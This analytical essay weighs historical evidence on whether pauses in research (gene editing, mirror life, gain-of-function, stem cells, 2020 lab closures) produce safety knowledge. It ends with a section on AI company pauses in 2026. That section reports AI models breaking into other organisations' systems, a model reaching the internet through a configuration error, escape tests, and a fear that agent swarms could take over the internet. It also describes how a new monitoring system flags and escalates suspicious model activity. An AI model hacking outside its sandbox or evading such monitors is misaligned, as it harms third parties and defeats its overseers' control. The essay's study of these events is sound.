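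If laboratories had stopped editing embryos from 2015 to 2020, as a few scientists wanted, they would have delayed the two 2020 studies, which produced some of the most important safety knowledge in this field. Scientists could still have found the large deletions in mouse cells, but they would have had to guess whether human embryos lost chromosomes in the same way.

The case for the restrictions on clinical use is much better, because without them clinics might have begun offering edited embryos before anyone knew about the missing chromosomes. He Jiankui's experiment had already led to three births by the time the 2020 studies came out. But most clinics might have waited anyway, because the technique was clearly unreliable.

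### An alarm about something nobody can make

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life mostly uses one form of each. Chemists can make many of the opposite forms, and some may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, a living cell built entirely from these opposite forms. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, reports that experts think making one is impossible with current technology.

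In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. Predators and immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not recognise mirror ones. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, explains that the body's first defences rely on receptors that probably wouldn't respond to mirror molecules. Several members of the group had once hoped to create mirror organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated that the capability was at least a decade away.

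Mirror life is unusually useful for separating alarm from other causes. No accident had happened, so an accident can't explain the research that followed. Scientists also couldn't pause the creation of mirror bacteria, because they weren't able to create them. Some did give up the goal, which is a kind of stop, but it was a distant ambition rather than an experiment they were about to do.

The alarm came from research, which the group published in a 299-page technical report alongside its warning. That report is probably the most substantial piece of safety knowledge on the subject, but it was not a result of the alarm.

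Some of the later research might also have happened anyway. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, a presentation for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, lists warnings from 1992 and 2010 that mirror organisms might have no natural enemies. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded nearly $4 million in two grants for work towards building mirror cells. According to the NSF's summary of one grant, the researchers would also predict the effects of mirror molecules on the body and propose new ways to assess the risks. So the NSF was already funding some risk research five years before the alarm, as a small part of a project to build mirror cells.

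By autumn 2026, the alarm had led to much discussion. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which wants a worldwide agreement not to create mirror life, asked the National Academies for a workshop. The Academies held it in September 2025 and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The fund also sponsored a session at an immunology meeting in April 2026, where speakers discussed the danger and the medical uses of mirror molecules, according to AAI's *Mirror image biomolecules* (2026). Not everyone wanted to stop. At a symposium described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a Japanese researcher argued that synthesising mirror life would greatly speed up work on drugs and materials such as mirror silk.

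There were also new technical results, though most came from computers or from existing evidence. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* (2026) used simulations to estimate that existing antibiotics would bind less well to mirror versions of the molecules they attack. If that is right, doctors would need new drugs, perhaps mirror versions of the old ones. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (2026) proposes detecting mirror molecules by how they interact with light.

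Imperiale and Casadevall, in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026), found some reassurance in older vaccine research. The bacterium that causes anthrax has a coating made from the mirror form of an amino acid, a building block of proteins. A vaccine containing this material produced antibodies, so the immune system would have some defence against mirror bacteria. They caution that the body probably couldn't produce the stronger response that needs help from T cells, because it can't cut up mirror proteins in the usual way.

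New money specifically for experiments came more slowly. In July 2026, 19 months after the warning, the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded a grant to Matthew Lakin's laboratory at the University of New Mexico, according to the Lakin Lab's website. The project will study how mirror DNA interacts with the machinery of cells, without using living cells. The NSF's *Probing the Interactions of Mirror DNA with Cellular Machinery using Cell-Free Systems* cites concern about mirror bacteria as a reason for the work, so the alarm probably contributed to the funding. The grant is worth $400,000, about a tenth of what the NSF awarded in 2019 for work towards building mirror cells.

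The Sloan Foundation gave $30,000 in 2024 for scientists to discuss the threat from mirror life. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* describes another project that is working out which lines of research could lead to mirror life and what each step would require. This could be valuable safety knowledge, even without experiments, because governments need to know which work to restrict.

Alarm without a pause therefore produced relevant research in less than two years. It also led the NSF to fund an experiment on the hazard sooner than the 1974 letter led NIH to propose a research programme, though a single small grant is much easier to arrange. Most of the work so far is cheap and indirect. That may be unavoidable, because the most direct experiment would be to make a mirror bacterium and see what it infects, which is what the scientists want to prevent.

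A new US policy on dangerous research, in place since July 2026, comes closer to a stop. A footnote in the policy prohibits the creation of mirror organisms, according to *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026). The policy can't have caused the earlier research, and it delays nothing for now because nobody is ready to create a mirror organism. If the prohibition still holds when somebody is, it may give researchers years of additional time.

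### The stem cell funding limits of 2001

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin became the first to isolate them from human embryos. Scientists had to destroy the embryos to obtain the cells, which many people considered wrong. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that scientists could use federal money to study existing human embryonic stem cell lines, but not to create or study new ones.

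Opponents objected on moral grounds, and no accident or new safety finding had prompted the limits. Scientists could still use private or state money. The policy opened the first clear route to federal grants for this research, but the Clinton administration had led scientists to expect more generous terms.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used difference-in-differences to estimate the limits' effect on American research. To gauge how stem cell research might have developed without the limits, they compared it with RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. Both fields had an American breakthrough in 1998, and scientists considered them similarly important, but RNA interference had no comparable restrictions. Researchers also couldn't easily switch between the two fields.

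They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. To measure how much research was building on these, they counted the American and foreign papers that cited them each year. If American science was generally losing ground to the rest of the world, the citations to the RNA interference papers should show it. Any additional loss in stem cell research could then be due to the limits.

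By this measure, American stem cell research was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The gap was about 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer detectable.

American scientists found ways around the limits. The 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, probably because they could raise private money. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, which had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists kept this research physically separate from anything federally funded. Scientists at less wealthy institutions, who depended more on federal grants, recovered only partly. Work by Americans with foreign co-authors dropped in 2001 but not afterwards.

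A safety pause that only withdrew government money would probably also let some research continue. Researchers could look for private money or foreign partners, so the delay to their work could be much shorter than the restriction. Organisations with plenty of money would probably lose the least time.

American output in 2001 was already about 51 per cent lower than expected, even though Bush did not announce the policy until August of that year and a project typically takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged scientists before any policy existed. If so, the threat of a stop can also slow research, and a study that counts losses only from the day a stop takes effect will miss some of them.

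The exact size of the estimate is open to doubt. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for stem cell research, hoping to gain an advantage. If they did so partly because of the American limits, those limits raised foreign output, and the comparison exaggerates how much research the United States lost. Citations also miss research that takes an entirely new direction and has no reason to cite the original papers.

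The choice of comparison field also matters. When Furman and colleagues compared human embryonic stem cells with adult and animal stem cells, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They did not trust this comparison, because scientists who couldn't get money for one kind of cell could move to the other. Many laboratories used both kinds, so the limits may have affected both. But something else may instead have been holding back American stem cell research as a whole. When Furman and colleagues used a varied group of papers from the same journals as the comparison, the results were closer to their main estimate.

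The study measures the effect of a partial stop on research output, not on safety knowledge. Very little of the research was about hazards, and the limits were not introduced to give scientists time to study hazards. The results are relevant to a safety pause mainly when safety research depends on the stopped work.

### The laboratories that closed in 2020

In March 2020, universities in many countries closed most of their laboratories to slow the spread of Covid-19. People were very alarmed by the virus, but not by the experiments that stopped; a chemist working on batteries, for example, had no new reason to think batteries were dangerous.

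The following month, a team led by the economist Kyle Myers asked about 4,500 heads of research groups in the United States and Europe how they were spending their time. On average, their working week had fallen from about 61 hours to 54, and the time they spent on research had fallen by about a quarter. In fields that depend on laboratory experiments, such as chemistry and biology, research time had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent. Scientists with young children lost more research time than those without. Many of them spent their time away from the laboratory looking after their families rather than thinking about their work.

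When the team surveyed scientists again in January 2021, research hours had largely recovered. But scientists who were not working on Covid-19 reported starting noticeably fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019. Records of hours worked would not have shown this loss, and it would not show up in publications until later.

Journals received many more manuscripts in the spring of 2020 than a year earlier. Many were about Covid-19, but some scientists used the lab closures to write up experiments they had already finished. A safety pause could similarly produce a burst of papers about risk based on data collected before it began.

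These surveys, like the stem cell study, measured research activity in general, not safety knowledge. They probably overstate how much a narrower pause would reduce research. A biologist who agrees not to do one kind of experiment can still use her laboratory for others, and her children are still at school. She may also have a good reason to study the hazard that prompted the pause, unlike most of the scientists who were at home in 2020.

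In 2020, many universities closed laboratories but let those studying the coronavirus stay open. Scientists in those laboratories learned a great deal about the virus amid the alarm, with money and permission to continue. There is little reason to think they would have learned less if laboratories in other fields, such as battery chemistry, had also stayed open.

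## Evidence from documents and duplicate discoveries

A historian can learn why people ordered a particular study by reading their contracts, minutes and letters. Comparing fields can't explain this, though it can suggest how much a pause tends to add.

Political scientists call this process tracing. Researchers judge a causal claim within a single case by asking how likely each document would be to exist if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sets out four tests for such evidence, which build on work by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The two most useful for studying pauses are the hoop test and the smoking-gun test.

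A claim has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing doesn't prove it. For example, a man can't have committed a murder in Leeds unless he was there that day, but several hundred thousand other people were there too. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing it does little to disprove it. According to BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, the name refers to a suspect holding a gun that has just been fired. A suspect found without a gun may still be guilty, since he could have thrown it away.

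One hoop test for the claim that a pause caused a study is whether the study was ordered after the decision to pause. A smoking gun would be a letter from an official saying that the agency would not be funding the study if the experiments were still running.

### From a memo to odds

Suppose a historian puts the odds that a pause caused a study at 1 to 1. She then finds a memo in which an official mentions the pause while asking for the study. She thinks there was a 40 per cent chance of such a memo if the pause caused the study and a 10 per cent chance if it didn't. The first figure is four times the second, so she multiplies her odds by four to get 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 per cent.

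This table uses the same arithmetic to show how the two tests differ. The probabilities are invented, and the odds start at 1 to 1 each time.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the pause caused the study | Chance if it did not | Odds after finding it | Odds after looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| The memo | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
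| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1.2 |

The historian has to estimate the probabilities herself. A colleague could read the same memo and reach different odds, but the two could see where their estimates differ. She also can't multiply the odds by four again each time she finds another document that copies the first. Agencies often reuse each other's wording, so five announcements may amount to one piece of evidence.

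### The funding pause of 2014

In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that as many as 75 of its staff might have come into contact with live anthrax. In July, staff found old vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and the CDC revealed that one of its laboratories had accidentally shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other agent new or stronger abilities. The most famous examples of that research were the 2011 ferret experiments. The Congressional Research Service (2025) attributes what the government did next to both the accidents and the argument about those experiments.

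On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for projects that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. Work under existing contracts stopped too, and the government asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Computer modelling and experiments that did not produce infectious virus could continue, according to answers the U.S. Government (2014) published in November. The pause initially affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions. It lasted until December 2017.

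When it announced the pause, the U.S. Government (2014) also promised a study. It said the pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, would lead the process, and the National Research Council would hold a conference. The government expected all this to take less than a year.

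In March 2015 NIH awarded Gryphon Scientific, a small consulting firm in Maryland, a $1.1 million contract to analyze the risks and benefits. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* traces the contract to the October announcements. A draft report by the NSABB (2016) says that NIH commissioned the analysis to inform the panel's deliberations, along with a separate study of the ethics.

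The claim that the pause policy led to the study therefore passes the hoop test easily. NIH awarded the contract five months after the pause began, for a process the government had announced the same day as the pause. NIH seems unlikely to have bought the same study that spring without the policy.

But the policy had two parts, a stop and an order to assess the risks, and the documents are less clear about how the two were related. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) told scientists that funding would stop "so that a deliberative process can be undertaken", which makes the stop sound necessary for the assessment. The November answers say more mildly that the pause "will allow" an assessment. Minutes of the NSABB (2014) describe a deliberative process with a "concomitant" pause, which means only that the two happened together.

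These phrases are weak evidence, because a government that had stopped funding out of embarrassment over accidents would also want to say it had a good purpose. The NIH notice and the November answers are also not independent, since both explain the decision in almost the same words, as a response to accidents that made the government reassess the risks. None of the three official explanations contains anything close to conclusive evidence, such as an admission that there would have been no study without the stop.

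There is also evidence that people already wanted the study before the pause began. In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, asked for experiments on potential pandemic viruses to be curtailed until there was a quantitative assessment of their risks and benefits. The accidents helped prompt this request, and the government cited them when it announced the pause, so they look like a common cause of both the pause and the study.

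The accidents and the pause could both be causes. In a note added to his article in 2019, Collier recommends newer work in which rival explanations do not always exclude each other. The accidents may have made officials want an assessment, and the frozen grants may have made them order it sooner.

### What Gryphon did

Gryphon mostly compared modified viruses with the natural strains they came from. Casagrande (2016), who led the work, describes it in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* as an eight-month study of accidents, deliberate misuse, and the benefits of the research.

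For accidents, the team multiplied three quantities: the probability that an infection occurs outside the laboratory's containment, the probability that the outbreak then escapes local control, and the harm a global outbreak would do. They estimated the first with fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that could combine to let a virus out, and the other two with models of how diseases spread. They also interviewed laboratory workers about details that papers leave out, such as how often people do ferret experiments and how many animals they infect.

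They found that even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. The worst combination, a flu strain that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 per cent of the people it infected, would be more dangerous than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits they considered carried less total risk than the 1918 pandemic virus.

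Making a coronavirus more contagious could also greatly increase the risk of a pandemic, although scientists had no animal model to test this. For flu, the team thought that publishing methods somebody could misuse would add little further risk, because scientists had already published most of them. A pause in 2014 was too late to prevent those publications.

Casagrande's team calculated that theft and sabotage would pose as much risk as accidents if someone secretly infected a member of the public, for example with a stolen virus, as rarely as once every 50 to 200 years. They concluded that laboratory security deserved as much attention as laboratory safety.

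These results count as safety knowledge, but they don't answer NIH's question of how likely an accident was in absolute terms. The team could only say which experiments were riskier than others. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) attributes this to missing data. The team had found that human error was the main source of risk. For example, a person was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. But almost nobody had measured how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories, so the team borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

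### Did the study need the stop?

Gryphon's methods suggest that the pause did not produce the safety knowledge. The team read papers, built models such as fault trees and interviewed people, all of which they could have done while the laboratories were working. The interviews relied on researchers who already knew how to do the work, so the team would have had less to learn if governments had never allowed it.

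More paused time would not have solved the problem of missing data either. Ritterson and Casagrande asked for a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, and for about $5 million a year for biosafety research and tracking. That was roughly 0.1 per cent of the budget of the NIH institute that studies infectious diseases. Researchers could have counted dropped tubes and ignored alarms in any laboratory, but only while it was working. The NSABB recommended a database of incidents, but Ritterson and Casagrande complained that the White House guidance of January 2017 did not mention one.

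The dates also suggest that most of the pause contributed nothing to the study.

| Date | Event | Months since the pause began |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause begins | 0 |
| March 2015 | NIH awards the contract | 5 |
| December 2015 | Gryphon's draft report | 14 |
| April 2016 | Gryphon's final report | 18 |
| May 2016 | The NSABB's recommendations | 19 |
| January 2017 | White House guidance on future policy | 27 |
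| December 2017 | Pause ends | 38 |

The pause lasted another 20 months after the final report, more than half its total length. Yet the study's reviewers had little time to check it. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complains of having less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages before the NSABB's January meeting. He commented only on the chapter on accidents.

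The best argument for the pause is that it kept up pressure to complete the risk assessment. Funding could not resume until there was a new policy, so scientists whose projects were on hold, and the agencies that funded them, had a reason to want the assessment finished. If the work had continued, officials might have delayed the assessment, as NIH did with its research on recombinant DNA risks. This is plausible for the five months before the contract, but the policy still took three years, so the pressure evidently wasn't strong enough to produce one in a single year.

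New policies followed the 2012 pause on bird flu transmission experiments, but nobody commissioned a study on Gryphon's scale, so a pause alone was not enough to produce one. Gryphon's study needed a commission, and the later pause probably did no more than make that somewhat more likely.

The pause more plausibly changed the order of events. After seven exemptions, 11 projects had to wait, and by the time funding resumed the government had Gryphon's analysis and a policy for reviewing such work. The government would have had the analysis by April 2016 even if those projects had continued, but some of the experiments might have been finished by then.

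### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order required agencies to suspend funding for such work and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In September the magazine Reason (2025) reported that the administration had missed its deadlines. The new policy came out on 28 July 2026 (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*), almost 15 months after the order.

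No study like Gryphon's seems to have accompanied it. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that in some clear cases the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks, and it prohibits federal funding for those. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya on the policy's principles, the first of which is that some categories of research are too risky to pursue.

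Two American governments each suspended funding for similar research for more than a year, but apparently only the one that ordered a risk assessment received one. This is further evidence that ordering the assessment mattered more than suspending the funding.

This is only one comparison, though, and the two governments wanted different things. In 2014 officials said they did not know which experiments should go ahead, whereas Bhattacharya had already decided by the 2025 signing, where Reason quotes him as saying that this research "does not protect us from pandemics". People who are sure of the answer have little reason to pay $1.1 million for a study, and officials in 2025 could still consult Gryphon's.

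### What participants remember about Asilomar

Documents rarely record what people would have done without a pause. The organisers of the Asilomar conference have given many interviews and written several accounts. They know things that no archive contains, but they have reasons to remember the moratorium as more useful or less useful than it was.

Paul Berg and his colleagues, who organised the Asilomar meeting, had good reasons to think well of the pause. They had asked scientists worldwide to stop, and the scientists did. Russo wrote 25 years later, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, that people generally regarded the meeting and its guidelines as a success. Berg told Grace that the openness of the process had earned scientists a lot of public trust. A scientist who values that trust may be reluctant to say that the pause achieved little.

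Others had reasons to play down what the pause taught. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter asking for the moratorium but soon changed his mind. At the end of the conference he voted against the organisers' statement, as did Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg. Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two pioneers of recombinant DNA, later criticised the process. A biologist who lost months of work to a danger that turned out to be imaginary is unlikely to credit the delay with teaching anyone much. Watson's 1974 signature is better evidence of what he thought then than anything he said after changing his mind.

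John Tooze's account of the European polyoma experiment has a similar problem. He says that many members of the EMBO committee wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments themselves, and he had worried that unwarranted fear would lead to rules that made the research almost impossible. He is also certain that his committee played a key role in getting NIH to relax its rules. He therefore had reasons to minimise the risk and to credit the committee rather than the moratorium, though this doesn't make him wrong.

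Berg, one of the organisers, told Grace that one of Asilomar's most important consequences was that it encouraged physical safety precautions in laboratories. Researchers from other fields had been rushing into the subject without knowing how to handle microorganisms, and Asilomar made them learn. That was valuable, but it mostly spread precautions that other people already knew. Berg's account is more convincing because the organisers had good reason to say that the moratorium led to important discoveries about the hazard, and he didn't emphasise any.

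Berg's emphasis works as a modest hoop test. If the seven-month stop had produced an essential finding about recombinant DNA, Berg, as the stop's leading advocate, would probably have mentioned it. But he was speaking to Grace about 40 years later, answering questions about lessons for other technologies, and might have forgotten it or left it out.

Participants can report what they did more reliably than they can judge what would otherwise have happened. If asked whether biologists would have developed weakened bacteria without the moratorium, Berg would be guessing. It would be more useful to ask the biologists who developed the bacteria what they were working on in June 1974 and whether they had already applied for funding to develop them.

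### If two teams found it, was it coming anyway?

When two teams independently make the same discovery, we can be fairly confident that the world would have had it even if one of them had never worked on it. If Darwin had not published his theory of evolution, for example, someone else would have. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, the sociologist Robert Merton held that simultaneous discoveries are the rule and that solitary ones need explaining. Many discoveries look solitary only because other scientists gave up when somebody beat them to it.

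The early evidence for this was a list of 148 cases of simultaneous discovery, collected by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas in 1922. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics harshly attacked them for being vague about what counted as the same discovery. *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) offers a more systematic method, using an algorithm to find pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together, inside the same brackets, as if they were interchangeable. The algorithm found 10,927 pairs in a database of biomedical research, many of them published back to back in the same issue of a journal.

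This number is small relative to the roughly 29 million papers in the database. Clancy reviews this research in *How common is independent discovery?* and concludes that simultaneous discovery is fairly rare. Several studies suggest that it happens to about 2 or 3 per cent of research projects, and others give much lower figures.

Clancy also calculates that if one researcher fails to make a discovery, and the chance of another making it is 3 per cent each year, there is about a 54 per cent chance (0.97²⁰) that nobody will have made it after 20 years. At that rate, a claim that a safety finding was bound to come soon anyway would usually be wrong.

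Safety findings that follow an alarm are probably duplicated more often than most, though. Clancy notes that duplication is more common when scientists can see in advance that a result will be important, and after an alarm a whole field can see which questions are important. For example, in 2020, with no pause in laboratory work, two teams reported that edited human embryos had lost pieces of chromosomes.

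### Twins with the same parent

Two teams also did the polyoma experiment, one at NIH and the other around Ken Murray in Britain, so the result did not depend on NIH. This does not show that the result would have come without the alarm, because the same people had raised the question both teams were answering. EMBO set up its committee to join the debate that Berg's letter had started, and the committee helped to set up Murray's experiment.

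Suppose, for illustration, that a rival team would turn up 10 per cent of the time if a finding was coming anyway, and 1 per cent of the time if it needed the pause. Discovering a rival then multiplies the odds that the finding was coming anyway by ten. But if the pause and the alarm around it would have drawn in rivals, raising the 1 per cent to 8 per cent, the odds rise by only a quarter. Historians therefore need to find out when and why each team started. A rival team that began before the alarm, or hadn't heard about it, is much stronger evidence that the finding was coming anyway than one that began the month after.

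In May 2014, before Gryphon's study and that summer's accidents, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani published a rough estimate that ten American laboratories working on such viruses for ten years would have a nearly 20 per cent chance of at least one accidental infection. Researchers were evidently working on the question already. However, the estimate was a short calculation in a paper about ethics, and Lipsitch and Galvani had no prospect of receiving $1.1 million to interview laboratory workers.

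If nobody can find a rival, the odds that the finding was coming anyway fall only slightly, from 1 to 1 to about 10 to 11 with the first set of invented numbers. Rivals are rare even for findings that need no special help, and some give up without leaving a trace. A duplicate discovery, by contrast, is convincing evidence that the finding was coming anyway, if the teams were truly independent.

Some fields keep records that make rival teams easier to find. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared database, usually before they publish. The deposits are confidential at first, so two teams can work out the shape of the same protein without knowing about each other. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) uses these records to identify races and their losers. The losing teams were only 2.6 per cent less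 likely to publish, so most rivals in this field do publish a paper.

In other fields, a historian could look at conference programmes, laboratory notebooks and grant applications. An application from before the alarm is especially useful because the alarm can't have caused it. But many applications fail, so an application shows only that somebody wanted to do the work. Agencies seldom publish rejected proposals, although we could learn a lot about what the moratorium changed from one written in 1973 to test recombinant bacteria in mice.

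The 2014 pause may have left unusually good records. NIH went on accepting applications for the paused research, and told reviewers to note those experiments without letting them affect the scores. Its files should therefore show which projects scientists still wanted to do and how reviewers rated them. They might also show whether researchers switched to safer methods, since NIH said it would discuss redirecting proposals to experiments that the pause allowed.

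### Racing and careless work

Paused time could also help by itself if it relieves the pressure to publish first. A scientist who fears a rival will publish before her may skip checks she would otherwise have made. Without that fear, the same people could do better work with the same money.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) use the same protein database to test whether racing makes research worse. The database suits this question because it scores each structure on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. They first predicted how much attention each protein would attract, using facts that scientists could see before starting. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted attention with those at the 10th.

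The more promising proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, that drop would move a structure from the middle to roughly the bottom quarter.

To check whether promising proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to fill gaps in the database. These groups care less about being first, and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty explained the poor quality, their work on promising proteins should have suffered just as much, but it suffered less. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they randomly told scientists from several fields that a project was more or less competitive. Those who believed competition was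 fierce expected to work faster and do fewer checks.

This is the best empirical support for a benefit from paused time itself, but it is indirect because nobody in the study paused and the study looked at protein structures rather than safety findings.

Most of the lost quality also came back eventually, when other teams repeated the work. Improving a structure usually takes a whole new experiment, at about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. For a safety question, late improvements could mean harm as well as expense. If the first, careless result is the only one available when somebody takes the dangerous step, a better one three years later comes too late. Careful work is therefore worth most on the milestone measure, which is also where the case for pauses is strongest.

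Whether a pause would make researchers more careful depends on who pauses. A laboratory that pauses alone still has rivals, and may hurry even more once it restarts. A pause that covers everyone ends competition in the paused work, but safety researchers may still compete with each other, perhaps harder than before if the alarm has made their subject fashionable. A fixed end date could also set off a rush to be ready first.

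In Hill and Stein's study, some groups worked more carefully while everyone else kept racing to publish. The careful groups' funders had asked them to fill a database and did not much mind who published first. An agency that wants careful safety research could offer the same terms without pausing any research, although it would still need the results before less careful groups took the next step.

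## Evidence from the AI pauses of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the laboratories to use that time to agree on safety protocols. None of the leading laboratories stopped, so we can't learn from the letter what paused time achieves, but it did start an argument about what researchers would have done with the time.

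Later that year, one opponent of the idea argued that AI had already been through something like a pause, and that alignment research had gone badly during it.

### The years before GPT-3

Until OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no system with anything like general abilities to experiment on. They mostly wrote theory, argued about philosophy online and ran small experiments with simple programs. The opponent considered nearly all of this useless for modern systems, and pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the leader in theoretical work, had admitted failure. Within a few years of getting large language models, researchers had learned to turn them into fairly helpful and harmless assistants. The opponent expected progress to stall again if a pause kept researchers from studying anything more powerful than GPT-4.

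But around 2020, researchers got better models and the field also got more people and much more money. Before then, it was poorly funded and so small that it would probably have achieved little even with GPT-3 to study. So this comparison has a confounder too, like many of the ones that defenders of pauses make. A fairer comparison would be between theorists and experimenters who had similar budgets in the same years.

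The early years also weren't much like a pause, because companies and universities kept building more powerful AI throughout. Alignment researchers had nothing to study, and they didn't get a delay in return. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, which was far more useful to them than anything they had in 2015. The opponent replied that OpenAI could already align GPT-4 pretty well, so there wasn't much left to learn from it, which is a better argument than the historical one.

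Amodei took a similar view of 2023 in his September 2026 essay. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In Gan's terms, he is claiming that the safety yield was close to zero in 2023 and is now high.

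Amodei is surely right that a model can't show researchers how it would break out of its test environment until it is able to. But researchers will presumably learn even more from the next generation of models, so the same reasoning could always justify waiting a little longer. Amodei argues against waiting because the danger has grown too. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet.

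### What stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic began to stop parts of their work in the summer of 2026, as incidents of AI models breaking into other organisations' systems came to light.

Much of what they stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and whatever earns a good score is reinforced. Each task comes with an environment, which consists of the computer set-up the model works in and a way of scoring the result. Companies usually run environments inside a sandbox, an isolated system that is supposed to keep the model away from everything else.

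| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The incidents, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | RL on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | The incidents | Hacking tests of unreleased models; higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk RL | Several weeks; some environments still paused on 31 August |
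| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access through a configuration error | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and development | At least six weeks |

Most of these facts come from the companies, which have reasons to make their pauses look costly and productive. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which should make such accounts easier to check. But the blogger thezvi writes that the evaluators have not received all the access promised.

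### OpenAI in August

The fullest account of the first pause is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. The two-week halt to RL gave its engineers time to strengthen sandboxes, disconnect more systems from the internet and monitor more of what the models did.

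OpenAI had good reasons to do all this whether or not it stopped training. Its models had just attacked another company, and it thought Astra might be more dangerous. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company insisted that its new measures were part of a general tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the attack.

The most elaborate result was a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). If a detector flags something suspicious, larger automated systems examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can see. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can rule out a problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models. The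 company already monitored the training runs it considered riskiest, so the new system partly extended an existing approach to more of its work.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety, and *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that it devoted more computing power to understanding how its models reason. But Axios also reports that several people who had led safety work there, including the head of safety systems, had recently left. The pause would deserve credit for any discoveries made with the added computing power only if OpenAI wouldn't have provided that power otherwise.

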